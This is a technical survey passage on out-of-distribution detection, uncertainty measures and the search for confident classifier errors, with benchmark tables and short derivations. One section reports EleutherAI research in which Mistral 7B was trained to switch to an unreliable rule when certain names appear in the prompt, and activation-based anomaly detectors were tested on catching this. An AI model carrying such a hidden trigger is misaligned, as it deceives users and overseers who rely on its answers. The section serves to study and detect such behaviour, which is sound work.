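| --- | --- | --- |
| Moth, no such label, called "umbrella" | Reject | Reject |
| Dragonfly in fog, called "dragonfly" | Accept | Accept |
| Dragonfly in fog, called "banana" | Accept | Reject |
| Half-hidden person, called "post" | Accept | Reject |

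Under the broader definition, which counts covariate-shifted inputs as out-of-distribution, a detector should reject both foggy dragonflies, even the one the model classifies correctly. The model-specific target avoids rejecting that one. It also fits natural adversarial examples better, since they are by definition inputs that a model gets wrong.

The original, class-based task is still worth keeping. An image's correct answer stays fixed, so the same test set can be used to compare detectors on many networks and after retraining. If the target is model-specific, the positives differ between networks, and a detector may score better only because a network's errors are easier to spot. People also sometimes need to know that an unknown class is present. If moths have no label and keep appearing, the right response is to add one, which differs from the response to a misclassified dragonfly.

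The last row of the table also shows that a detector that predicts errors gets credit for finding ambiguous inputs, which the definition of a natural adversarial example excludes. For a search, the sensible measure is probably the number of clear errors that labellers confirm among the top-ranked inputs, but neither target measures this directly.

### Standings in 2026

Pasarkar and Dieng compared twelve detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. Their own Vendi Novelty Score uses both the features and the classifier's output. It measures how much a new image would add to the diversity of each class's features, and weights the classes by the classifier's probabilities. The table shows the average AUROC for six of the twelve detectors. The ImageNet column averages results from a ResNet-50 and two transformers.

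| Detector | Based on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendi Novelty Score | Both | 93.1% | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled vectors | Features | 91.4% | 81.6% | 86.8% |
| GEN (generalised entropy) | Output | 90.3% | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| MSP | Output | 89.8% | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| k-th neighbour | Features | 92.2% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| SCALE | Output, after rescaling features | 85.1% | 81.3% | 76.7% |

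The method's inventors ran the comparison, and their method did not score highest on every model. On one of the transformers, a hybrid of the Mahalanobis distance and class probabilities beat it, 88.4% to 87.5%. On ImageNet, four of the eleven newer detectors did worse than MSP, a 2016 method that takes one line of code.

The type of network can matter more than the choice of detector. Hassan and colleagues found that SCALE averaged 94.7% over five sets of foreign images with ResNet-50, but 28.5% with Swin-B, a transformer. Pasarkar and Dieng explain that SCALE relies on ordinary images activating the features more strongly on average than foreign ones do, which isn't necessarily true in transformers. Choosing SCALE for its ResNet-50 results and then using it with Swin-B would have ranked the pool roughly backwards.

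Detector performance also depends on the kind of foreign image. On ImageNet, the k-th neighbour distance was the best of twelve detectors on textures, at 93.7%, but the second worst on SSB-Hard, whose unknown classes resemble known ones, at 57.5%.

Tuning a detector on one dataset can also make it worse on others. In *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested pulling each feature vector towards the nearest class before scoring it. By construction, this never lowers the evidence that an image belongs to a class, but it can still rank images wrongly. If the pull raises an ordinary image's evidence from 5 to 6 and a foreign image's from 4 to 7, the foreign image now ranks higher. Ignoring ties, the AUROC changes by the share of such pairs whose order the pull corrects minus the share whose order it makes wrong. One version of the pull raised the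 AUROC on held-out data but lowered it on every benchmark they transferred it to.

Speed matters when the pool is large. With ResNet-50, classifying and scoring an image took 0.78 milliseconds with the Vendi Novelty Score and 64.66 milliseconds with the scaled relative Mahalanobis distance. For ten million images on one graphics card, that is a little over two hours versus seven and a half days. The slower score may still be worth using if labels are expensive, and one could run it only on the images that a faster score ranks near the top.

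### Language models

A language model has an obvious candidate for an outlier score. It gives each token, a word or piece of a word, a probability based on the tokens before it. *Perplexity* summarises these for a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(token_i | earlier tokens))

High perplexity means that the model found the text hard to predict. This can mislead much as pixel density can. A list of surnames in a familiar kind of document is hard to predict, while a repetitive text on an unfamiliar subject may be easy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren et al., 2022) found perplexity unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to summarisation and translation models. Distances between embeddings, the models' internal feature vectors for the texts, worked better. Those models were small by current standards,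 and the result is best taken as the starting point of this line of work.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has since used several of the same estimators to detect when a language model works in an unusual way. Its researchers trained Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on sets of questions so that it answered accurately when the prompt contained one group of names ("Alice" and others) and followed an unreliable rule when it contained another ("Bob" and others). They gave the detectors the model's activations, the numbers inside its layers, on easy questions with Alice-type names. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-type cases among hard questions with new names.

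| Score | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.1% |
| Local outlier factor | 84.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, main directions only | 79.6% |
| Change in answers when the question is rephrased | 50.6% |

As with images, keeping only the main directions made the Mahalanobis distance worse. Measuring how much the answers shifted when the question was rephrased, which is closer to a test of the model's confidence, did no better than chance.

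The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 98.8% on seven of the ten question sets, but the averages also include poor results on the other three, which covered science questions, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The science questions were especially hard because the answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones. A detector trained on the easy questions would flag all the hard ones as unusual, whatever the name in the prompt.

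A score that uses the whole test collection raised the average AUROC to 93.6%. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have the same spread in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the test examples vary more. If many anomalies share a cause, they stretch the data in a common direction and become easier to find. The same method would work on a pool, but it would help less if each rare input were rare for a different reason.

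EleutherAI also split the results by whether the two rules gave the same answer to a question. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 86.6% where they agreed and 85.6% where they differed. It detected use of the unusual rule about equally well whether or not that rule changed the answer, so a high score did not indicate that the answer was wrong.

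## Why label uncertainty selects different inputs

Ranking inputs by label uncertainty gives different results from ranking them by rarity, because a model can make a confident prediction on a rare input and an uncertain one on a common input. The two rankings still overlap, since predictions are often uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

### Entropy and margin

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the probability of the top label. *Entropy* uses the whole distribution:

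H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 bits when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when K labels are equally probable. The *margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a small margin means high uncertainty. A photograph with probabilities of 87% for dog, 12% for wolf and 2% for sofa has an entropy of 0.64 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three labels, and a margin of 75 percentage points.

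With two classes, all three measures rank inputs in the same order. With more classes, they can differ. An input with predicted probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has an entropy of 1 bit and a margin of 0, while one with 60%, 20% and 20% has an entropy of 1.37 bits and a margin of 40 percentage points. A search by entropy would pick the second input before the first, and a search by margin would do the reverse. But every such measure depends only on the predicted probabilities, so two inputs with the same probabilities get the same score even if one is common and the other is rare.

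### Ambiguity and ignorance

A classifier may give two labels 50% each because the input is ambiguous (*aleatoric uncertainty*) or because the classifier lacked relevant training data (*epistemic uncertainty*). More training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. The output of a single network doesn't distinguish between the two.

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their answers. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call these deep ensembles the gold standard. They also take a lot of compute, because every network has to process every input in the pool.

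Suppose an ensemble has M members, member m predicts the probabilities p_m, and p̄ is their average. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members measures the aleatoric part, and I, the *mutual information* between the label and the model's parameters, measures the epistemic part. In Bayesian notation, with parameters w and training data D,

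I(y; w | x, D) = H(y | x, D) − E_w[H(y | x, w)]

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as the reduction in label uncertainty from knowing the parameters. If the ensemble members agree, learning which of them is right would tell us nothing more about the label, so I is zero.

The table applies the formula to ensembles of two, with "person" and "not a person" as the labels.

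| Input | Members' probability of "person" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure half hidden by a van | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Costumed pedestrian, members disagree | 99%, 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Costumed pedestrian, members share the error | 1%, 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Entropy gives the hidden figure and the disputed pedestrian the same score. Mutual information selects only the disputed pedestrian, as a search for clear mistakes should. Neither measure selects the pedestrian whom both members confidently reject.

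A simpler measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.24 for the disputed pedestrian and zero for the other two. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) relates the two measures mathematically. They roughly agree when the members' predictions are close to Gaussian with similar variances, but can differ otherwise.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) gives the standard argument for the split, which is that active learning and similar tasks can target only the reducible part. But Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the boundary between the parts is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen model and features. For instance, if the car had a second camera with a view behind the van, the hidden figure might no longer be ambiguous.

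Wimmer and colleagues also question the formula in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). For example, under complete ignorance, when every probability of "person" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the average entropy is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. The formula then attributes most of the uncertainty to ambiguity in the picture, although we don't know whether the picture is ambiguous. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites this criticism as a reason to look for other measures.

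### Four points

The difference between uncertainty and rarity is clearest when we know the true distributions. Suppose a feature space has two dimensions and two equally common classes. The first class is a Gaussian centred on (0, 0) and the second is a Gaussian centred on (4, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The density at a point (x₁, x₂) is

p(x) = (1/4π) · [exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2) + exp(−((x₁ − 4)² + x₂²)/2)]

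Bayes' rule gives the log odds of the first class:

log [p(first | x) / p(second | x)] = ((x₁ − 4)² + x₂² − x₁² − x₂²) / 2 = 8 − 4x₁

The terms with x₂ cancel, so moving a point up or down changes its density but not its label probabilities.

| Point | Density | Probability of first class | Entropy | Ensemble mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.08 | 0.9997 | 0.004 bits | 0.00002 bits |
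| (0, 5) | 0.0000003 | 0.9997 | 0.004 bits | 0.00006 bits |
| (2, 0) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.001 bits |
| (2, 5) | 0.00000008 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |

If there is only enough money to label two inputs, searching by entropy, margin or MSP selects (2, 0) and (2, 5), while searching for low density selects (2, 5) and (0, 5). No score computed from the label probabilities can distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 5), although (0, 5) is about 270,000 times rarer.

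The last column is for an ensemble of linear classifiers, each fitted to its own 10,000 training examples. It uses the standard large-sample approximation for logistic regression. Even this measure ranks the common, ambiguous point (2, 0) above the rare, clear point (0, 5). A training set of 10,000 examples has on average only 0.003 examples with x₂ above 5, so the classifiers have almost no data near (0, 5). They still agree there because linear classifiers extrapolate from the crowded regions. Neural networks are more flexible and would probably disagree more in the empty region, but the amount depends on the networks as well as the data.

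The classifiers are also *right* about (0, 5), so a search by density would spend a label there without finding an error. Rarity is useful only because a learned classifier can go wrong where data are scarce. Suppose a network learned the log odds

8 − 4x₁ − 0.02x₂⁴

The extra term changes the log odds by less than 0.3 for 95% of training examples, so it would be hard to detect from the training set. But at (0, 5) it subtracts 12.5 from the log odds, and the network now gives the wrong class a probability of 98.9%. The entropy there is 0.09 bits, compared with 1 bit at (2, 0), so a search by label uncertainty would miss this mistake. The density has not changed, so a search by density would still rank the point near the top.

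### More data, less disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty should be high where training examples are scarce, so it is the most promising link between label uncertainty and rarity. But the link weakens as the training set grows. Li and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that with unlimited data from the training distribution, a model becomes certain of its parameters and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though foreign inputs would still exist. In the four-point example, the ensemble's mutual information shrinks towards zero as we collect more examples, while the density at (0, 5) stays at 0.0000003.

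They tested this on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They fitted a final layer to three classes (airplane, dog and truck) and approximated the range of parameters plausible given the data. As they added training data, this range narrowed and detection of foreign images got worse, approaching that of a single fixed set of parameters.

A classifier can also be uncertain about pictures that aren't rare. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these pictures, and several networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet pictures. Scores based on the classifier's output distinguished them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. A search by label uncertainty would therefore send the labellers many ordinary pictures with several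 objects, such as a dog on a sofa.

### Confidence far from the data

One might hope that a network at least becomes unsure when an input is extremely unlike its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network does the opposite. Its layers use the *ReLU* function, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof takes four steps:

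1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Let k* be the class with the largest v_k · x.
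4. The softmax probability of k* is

1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k*} exp(−α(v_k* − v_l) · x + a_l − a_k*))

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The proof assumes that no two classes have identical rows of V in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also excludes the few directions in which two classes tie for the largest v_k · x. It covers convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling, but not transformers, for example, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

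The linear classifier from the four-point example shows the effect. It gives the first class 98.2% at (1, 5), is undecided twice as far out at (2, 10), and gives the second class 99.97% at (4, 20). None of these points is near any training data. Straight up from (0, 0) is one of the exceptional directions. The difference between the two classes' scores is constant along it, so the confidence stays at 99.97%.

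Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, but it doesn't help here because a larger α cancels the division. A different architecture can avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that the label probabilities become nearly equal far from the data if each logit is a weighted sum of bumps around the training points, as in a radial basis function network.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until networks were 99.9% confident in a label. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers, and most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. But when they forced the pixel values back into the valid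 range, the networks still assigned a label with more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images.

They also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise, including noise altered to raise the networks' confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on images of house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%. Average confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's, stayed at 76.4%. Natural adversarial examples are usually more like the CIFAR-100 photographs than like noise. The theorem shows that networks don't have to become less confident far from their training data, but it doesn't explain why a network confidently mislabels a dragonfly.

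It also applies to only one network at a time. Separate networks can each become certain of a different class, and ensemble disagreement would then still be high. If the networks share a mistake, ensemble disagreement won't reveal it.

### Unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls errors a model makes with high confidence *unknown unknowns*, and errors it is unsure about *known unknowns*. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) uses the same terms to describe the aim of the CATS4ML challenge, which was to find natural adversarial examples that many models confidently get wrong.

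Attenberg and colleagues studied classifiers that flag web pages with hate speech or adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. Random checks are an impractical way to find the worst errors. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier gets 5% of each kind of page wrong, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed. Active learning would have the reviewer check pages with uncertain scores, which excludes the unknown unknowns because these are by definition errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

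They instead paid people to find pages that would fool the classifier. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. They compared these pages with a sample that had equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among pages people submitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |
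| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors people found were pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the sample were near misses. Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on the submitted pages to see whether the errors followed a pattern. They concluded that the errors formed coherent areas that the classifier missed, rather than just isolated outliers. A search by density may still find such errors, since a coherent group of pages can be rare in the *training* data. But a score that compares each input with the rest of the pool is less suited to finding them, because the members of such a group have many neighbours there.

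In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated more of the search. In their main example, the training set contains black dogs and white or brown cats, so a model can separate the classes by colour alone. It then confidently labels a white dog "cat". The researchers assume that such errors cluster together and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. Without these assumptions, no search would beat random checking.

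Their method starts from the inputs that the model assigns to one chosen class with confidence above a threshold, which was 65% in the experiments. It then has two stages:

1. Divide these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. Each group has a short description, such as the presence of certain image patches.
2. Have a person label one input from each group. After that, repeatedly choose a group and label another random input from it. The choice favours groups where people have found many errors and groups that they have hardly checked.

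The second stage is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. A group runs out of errors as people label its inputs, so the method gives the group's old results less weight each time someone samples it again.

The researchers tested this on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They used half for training and removed all black cats and all dogs that weren't black from that half. The search could label 20% of the pictures that the model confidently classified as cats. It soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly avoided a group of white cats. It did better than random selection, selection by lowest confidence, and two outlier scores that measured each picture's distance to the training data.

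The outlier scores did poorly even though they used the training data and the winning method did not. A white dog has the colour of a familiar cat and the shape of a familiar dog, so it may not be far from either. But the features here only recorded which patches a picture contained, and the main model was a decision tree. Distances between a neural network's feature vectors might work better, or worse if the network also relies on colour and places white dogs among the cats. The results show more clearly that labels collected early in a search can improve the rest of it, which is impossible with a fixed ranking.

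*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. It derives readable rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, then asks workers to find cases that contradict those rules.

### Evidence from text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested directly when density or confidence works better. They divide the features of a text into *semantic* features, which help to determine the label, and *background* features, which don't. In a film review, "best" is semantic and "movie" is background. If the two kinds of feature are independent, then

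p(y | x) ∝ p(semantic features | y) · p(y)

The background drops out, just as x₂ did in the four-point example. A score based on label probabilities should therefore miss a *background shift*, a form of covariate shift in which mainly the background features change. A density model responds to both background features and those that matter for the label, but a change in the few that matter may be hard to detect among the rest.

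They measured confidence with the MSP of RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters that they trained further as a classifier. They measured density with the perplexity of GPT-2, a model of similar size that they trained further on the same texts. The table gives the AUROC for five of their 14 pairs of datasets.

| Shift | Training texts | Foreign texts | Perplexity | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
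| Semantic | News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Semantic | DBPedia, four classes | DBPedia, ten other classes | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Background | SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Background | SNLI (sentence pairs) | MNLI (pairs from other genres) | 96.7% | 75.6% |
| Background | MNLI | RTE (pairs from another domain) | 68.0% | 76.5% |

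Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift, averaging 87.9% to MSP's 67.4%. MSP did better on the pairs with a semantic shift, but there were only two. Controlled tests showed the same pattern, with perplexity improving as more unrelated text was added to the film reviews and MSP improving as more news topics were moved out of the training set. The gap between the methods also depends on the classifier. A larger RoBERTa model closed much of it for film and business reviews, perhaps because the model had learned some background features.

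A detector can identify out-of-distribution texts without finding errors. The classifier trained on SST-2 had an accuracy of 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on Yelp reviews. In a pool that mixed the two, ranking by perplexity would put the Yelp reviews at the top even though the classifier was about as accurate on them. MSP did little better than chance at detecting the Yelp reviews because the classifier was confident and usually right. Accuracy fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 77.9% on MNLI, so a search that favoured the out-of-distribution texts there would have found more errors.

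Both scores did badly on most of the test sets that researchers designed to expose weaknesses in language models. MSP was close to chance on many of them because the classifiers relied on misleading cues and were overconfident. Perplexity had an AUROC of 98.3% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built from unusual templates, but only 4.5% on pairs that differed by an antonym. The second sentence in such a pair repeats most of the first, and language models assign high probability to repeated text. On film reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse their meaning, the AUROC was 53.5% for perplexity and 63.7% for MSP.

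No one seems to have since replicated the whole comparison. The closest check comes from Li and colleagues, who trained BART, another language model, on MNLI. At the threshold that accepts 95% of MNLI texts, uncertainty scores also accepted more than 95% of SNLI texts and more than 92% of texts from QNLI, a question-answering dataset. This supports the finding that confidence misses background shifts, but they didn't test perplexity on these pairs. Ren and colleagues found perplexity unreliable for summarisation and translation, so its advantage may not carry over to every task.

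### Errors in crowded regions

Density, by contrast, does not depend on the labels, so a density score does not flag inputs where two classes meet in a dense part of feature space. In the four-point example, even the best possible classifier gets half of the inputs at (2, 0) wrong, although the density there is still a quarter of that at the centre of the first class.

The best classifier for the two Gaussians misclassifies about 2.3% of all inputs. Suppose we can label 1% of a very large pool. If we label the most uncertain inputs, the classifier will be wrong on 45% of them. If we label the rarest, it will be wrong on 2.7%, which is hardly better than choosing at random. If the only aim is to find as many errors as possible, selecting by uncertainty is far better here.

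The example favours uncertainty because the classifier uses the exact probabilities, so it makes only unavoidable errors, on inputs whose features don't determine the label. If people can't tell the classes apart either, these errors are not natural adversarial examples. But real classifiers also make avoidable errors in crowded regions. A network may give "muffin" and "bagel" nearly equal probabilities for a common kind of picture that any person would label correctly, and a density score would rank that picture near the bottom. Attenberg and colleagues likewise acknowledge that labelling only low-confidence pages would have found the most errors, all of them known unknowns.

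Feature-space outlier detection and label uncertainty both miss confident mistakes in crowded regions of feature space. For example, if a network places other muffin-shaped objects among the muffins, their feature vectors have many neighbours and the network gives one label a high probability. Finding these mistakes requires either a person to look at the pictures or labels from similar pictures that have already revealed the mistake.

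## Are natural adversarial examples outliers?

Confident mistakes in crowded regions of feature space are a problem for density-based search, which assumes that mistakes tend to lie elsewhere. The argument for such a search has four premises:

1. Models err most where training data are sparse.
2. Inputs from sparse regions also land in sparse regions of feature space.
3. The density estimator ranks those regions correctly.
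4. The inputs with the lowest estimated density are valid inputs that people can label.

If all four are true, the sparsest part of a pool should contain an unusually large share of natural adversarial examples. This can hold even if most natural adversarial examples are not outliers. Suppose the model's error rate is five times as high in the sparsest 1% of a pool as in the whole pool. Labelling that 1% would find 5% of all the errors, which can make the search worthwhile even though the other 95% are elsewhere in the pool.

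### Errors where examples are few

Checking whether models err most on poorly represented inputs requires a measure of how well the training data represent an example. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) compared five such measures in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*. They deliberately left "outlier" undefined to see whether different definitions pick out the same examples.

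| Measure | An example counts as an outlier if |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial distance | A small change to its pixels changes the predicted class |
| Holdout retraining | The model's output for it shifts a lot after further training on other data |
| Ensemble agreement | Models of different sizes, trained on different subsets, disagree about it |
| Confidence | Such models give their top label a low probability on average |
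| Private training | Only models trained with little added noise classify it reliably |

The last measure uses *differentially private* training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, so that a model can't learn from a few unusual ones.

The researchers computed all five measures on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found strong correlations overall. Ensemble agreement and confidence correlated most strongly, as expected, since they measure very similar things. Adversarial distance and holdout retraining were also closely correlated on the three smaller datasets. One exception was the digit 1, which is well represented according to confidence but an outlier according to adversarial distance, because models classify it with very high confidence even though a small change is enough to turn it into another digit.

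People partly agreed with the measures. About 400 online workers looked at grids of nine random images from one class and picked the most or the least representative. When they picked the least representative MNIST digit, 25% of their choices were in the lowest tenth by adversarial distance, compared with 10% expected from random choices. The highest possible figure is about 61%, because about 39% of the grids contain no digit from that tenth.

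All five measures depend on how trained models behave, and none of them estimates data density. The private-training measure also depends on whether the models classify an image correctly, so an image that they all get wrong is an outlier by definition. The correlations therefore can't show that errors occur where data are sparse.

Changing the training data gives better evidence. When Carlini and colleagues trained models on only the well-represented examples, the models lost accuracy almost entirely on outlier test examples. They ranked examples by adversarial distance, so some of these outliers were near a class boundary and would be error-prone anyway. Private training provides a cleaner case. The researchers found every 1 with serifs in the MNIST training set among the digits that private models had trouble with but the other measures rated as well represented. These 1s are legible but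 rare, and models that can't learn from small groups get them wrong.

Other evidence is mixed. In Waymo's driving data, an object's rarity is linked to a detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds. But the film-review classifier discussed earlier was just as accurate on business reviews, even though a density model scored them as very unusual.

A second source of error is misleading cues in the training data, such as the backgrounds that cause many ImageNet-A errors. These errors have little to do with scarcity, since a network may learn a cue precisely because it is common. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs of cows show grass, and the network comes to rely on it. A cow on a beach may then fool the network even though the other 50 photographs show cows without grass, so that region of the training data is not empty.

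A cue that often misled the network would raise its training loss, so the photographs in which a cue misleads are usually a minority. They are outliers in that sense, but many are rare only as combinations of familiar parts. The training set in Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiment contained no white dogs, although white animals and dogs were both common in it. Whether a density score can find such a combination depends on what the network's features represent.

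### Feature collapse

*Feature collapse* occurs when a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same feature vector. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) trace it to how classifiers learn. If a misleading cue predicts the labels well in the training data, the features may encode little besides that cue.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of dogs. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the feature vectors of the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

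Dogs were an unknown class here, but the features of known classes can also overlap. For example, a network that relies on colour might place white dogs among the cats.

Collapse also explains why a misread image can be both confidently classified and close to many training examples. The final layer computes the logits from the feature vector v as Wv + b, where W is its weight matrix and b a list of constants. For two images with vectors v and v′, the logits can differ by at most

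‖W‖ · ‖v − v′‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. If a dragonfly's vector is almost identical to a typical banana's, its logits must be too, and the classifier will call it a banana with a typical banana's confidence. Since its neighbours in feature space are bananas, every density estimator will rate it as ordinary.

A model can also make a confident mistake without collapse. Some changes to a feature vector leave the logits unchanged, so the dragonfly could have the logits of a banana and still lie far from the bananas in feature space. In that case, a density score can find it. We can't tell from confidence alone whether collapse has happened.

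To estimate how much information the features lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of both ordinary and foreign images. They treat its score as a rough upper limit for any feature-based detector, because a real detector never sees the foreign images in advance. The classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set of unknown classes. Larger networks lost less information, but progress was slow. The AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

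### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

One remedy is to stop the network from discarding so much. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, combine a constraint on the network with a simple density score. The constraint is called *bi-Lipschitz*. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂ with feature vectors f(x₁) and f(x₂), it requires

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

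where d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have feature vectors that are some distance apart. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

The method encourages both properties with residual connections and spectral normalisation. *Residual connections*, which ResNets already have, add a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). *Spectral normalisation* scales each layer's weight matrix using its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L below 1, then the block keeps every distance between 1 − L and 1 + L times its original value.

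The guarantee weakens with depth. With L = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance about a thousandfold. The lower bound also cannot hold for every possible input to a network like ResNet-50, which turns 150,528 numbers into 2,048, because any continuous function that reduces the number of dimensions in this way must send some different inputs to the same point. Photographs may still stay apart if they occupy a small enough part of the input space.

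After training, the method takes one more pass through the training set and fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors. Lee and colleagues gave all classes the same covariance matrix, but here each class has its own. The score for a feature vector v is its density under the whole mixture:

q(v) = Σ_y q(v | y) · q(y)

Low density means the classifier's answer is unreliable. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities shows whether the input is ambiguous.

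Mukhoti and colleagues tested this division on Dirty-MNIST, a digit dataset with many ambiguous digits added, using pictures of clothing as the out-of-distribution inputs. Feature density detected the clothing with an AUROC of 99.9% on a constrained ResNet-18, but 89.0% on VGG-16 and 71.4% on LeNet, which both lack residual connections. Softmax entropy scored between 83% and 84% on all three networks because ambiguous digits and clothing both made the classifiers uncertain.

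The difference also mattered when choosing which images to label. The pool had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. A model trained on digits selected by feature density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits, while one trained on digits selected by softmax entropy never got above about 50%.

The gains were smaller on harder data. The table gives the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images with a Wide-ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

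| Score | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet against ImageNet-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 50.7% |
| Mutual information of an ensemble | 97.2% | 91.3% | 55.5% |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 97.9% | 91.3% | 59.4% |

The method matches or beats an ensemble with a fraction of the computation, but its score of 59.4% is still close to chance. It reached 63.2% with a wider ResNet.

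It's also unclear how much the constraint contributes. Without spectral normalisation, the density score on CIFAR-10 still detected house numbers with an AUROC of 96.1% and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 90.9%. Adding spectral normalisation to VGG-16 made almost no difference. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections probably matter more, although a Wide-ResNet and VGG-16 differ in other ways too.

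The constraint works best in simple cases. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) uses a toy problem with two classes that form interlocking crescents in a plane. A model with an ordinary feature extractor makes confident predictions even far from the data, while the predictions of one with residual connections and spectral normalisation become uncertain there, as they should.

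The constraint preserves distances between inputs. Those distances can reflect the intended similarity for points in a plane, but for photographs they are differences in pixel values, which are a poor guide to similarity. Postels and colleagues suspect this is why stronger regularisation did not reliably improve methods that use this constraint in their tests.

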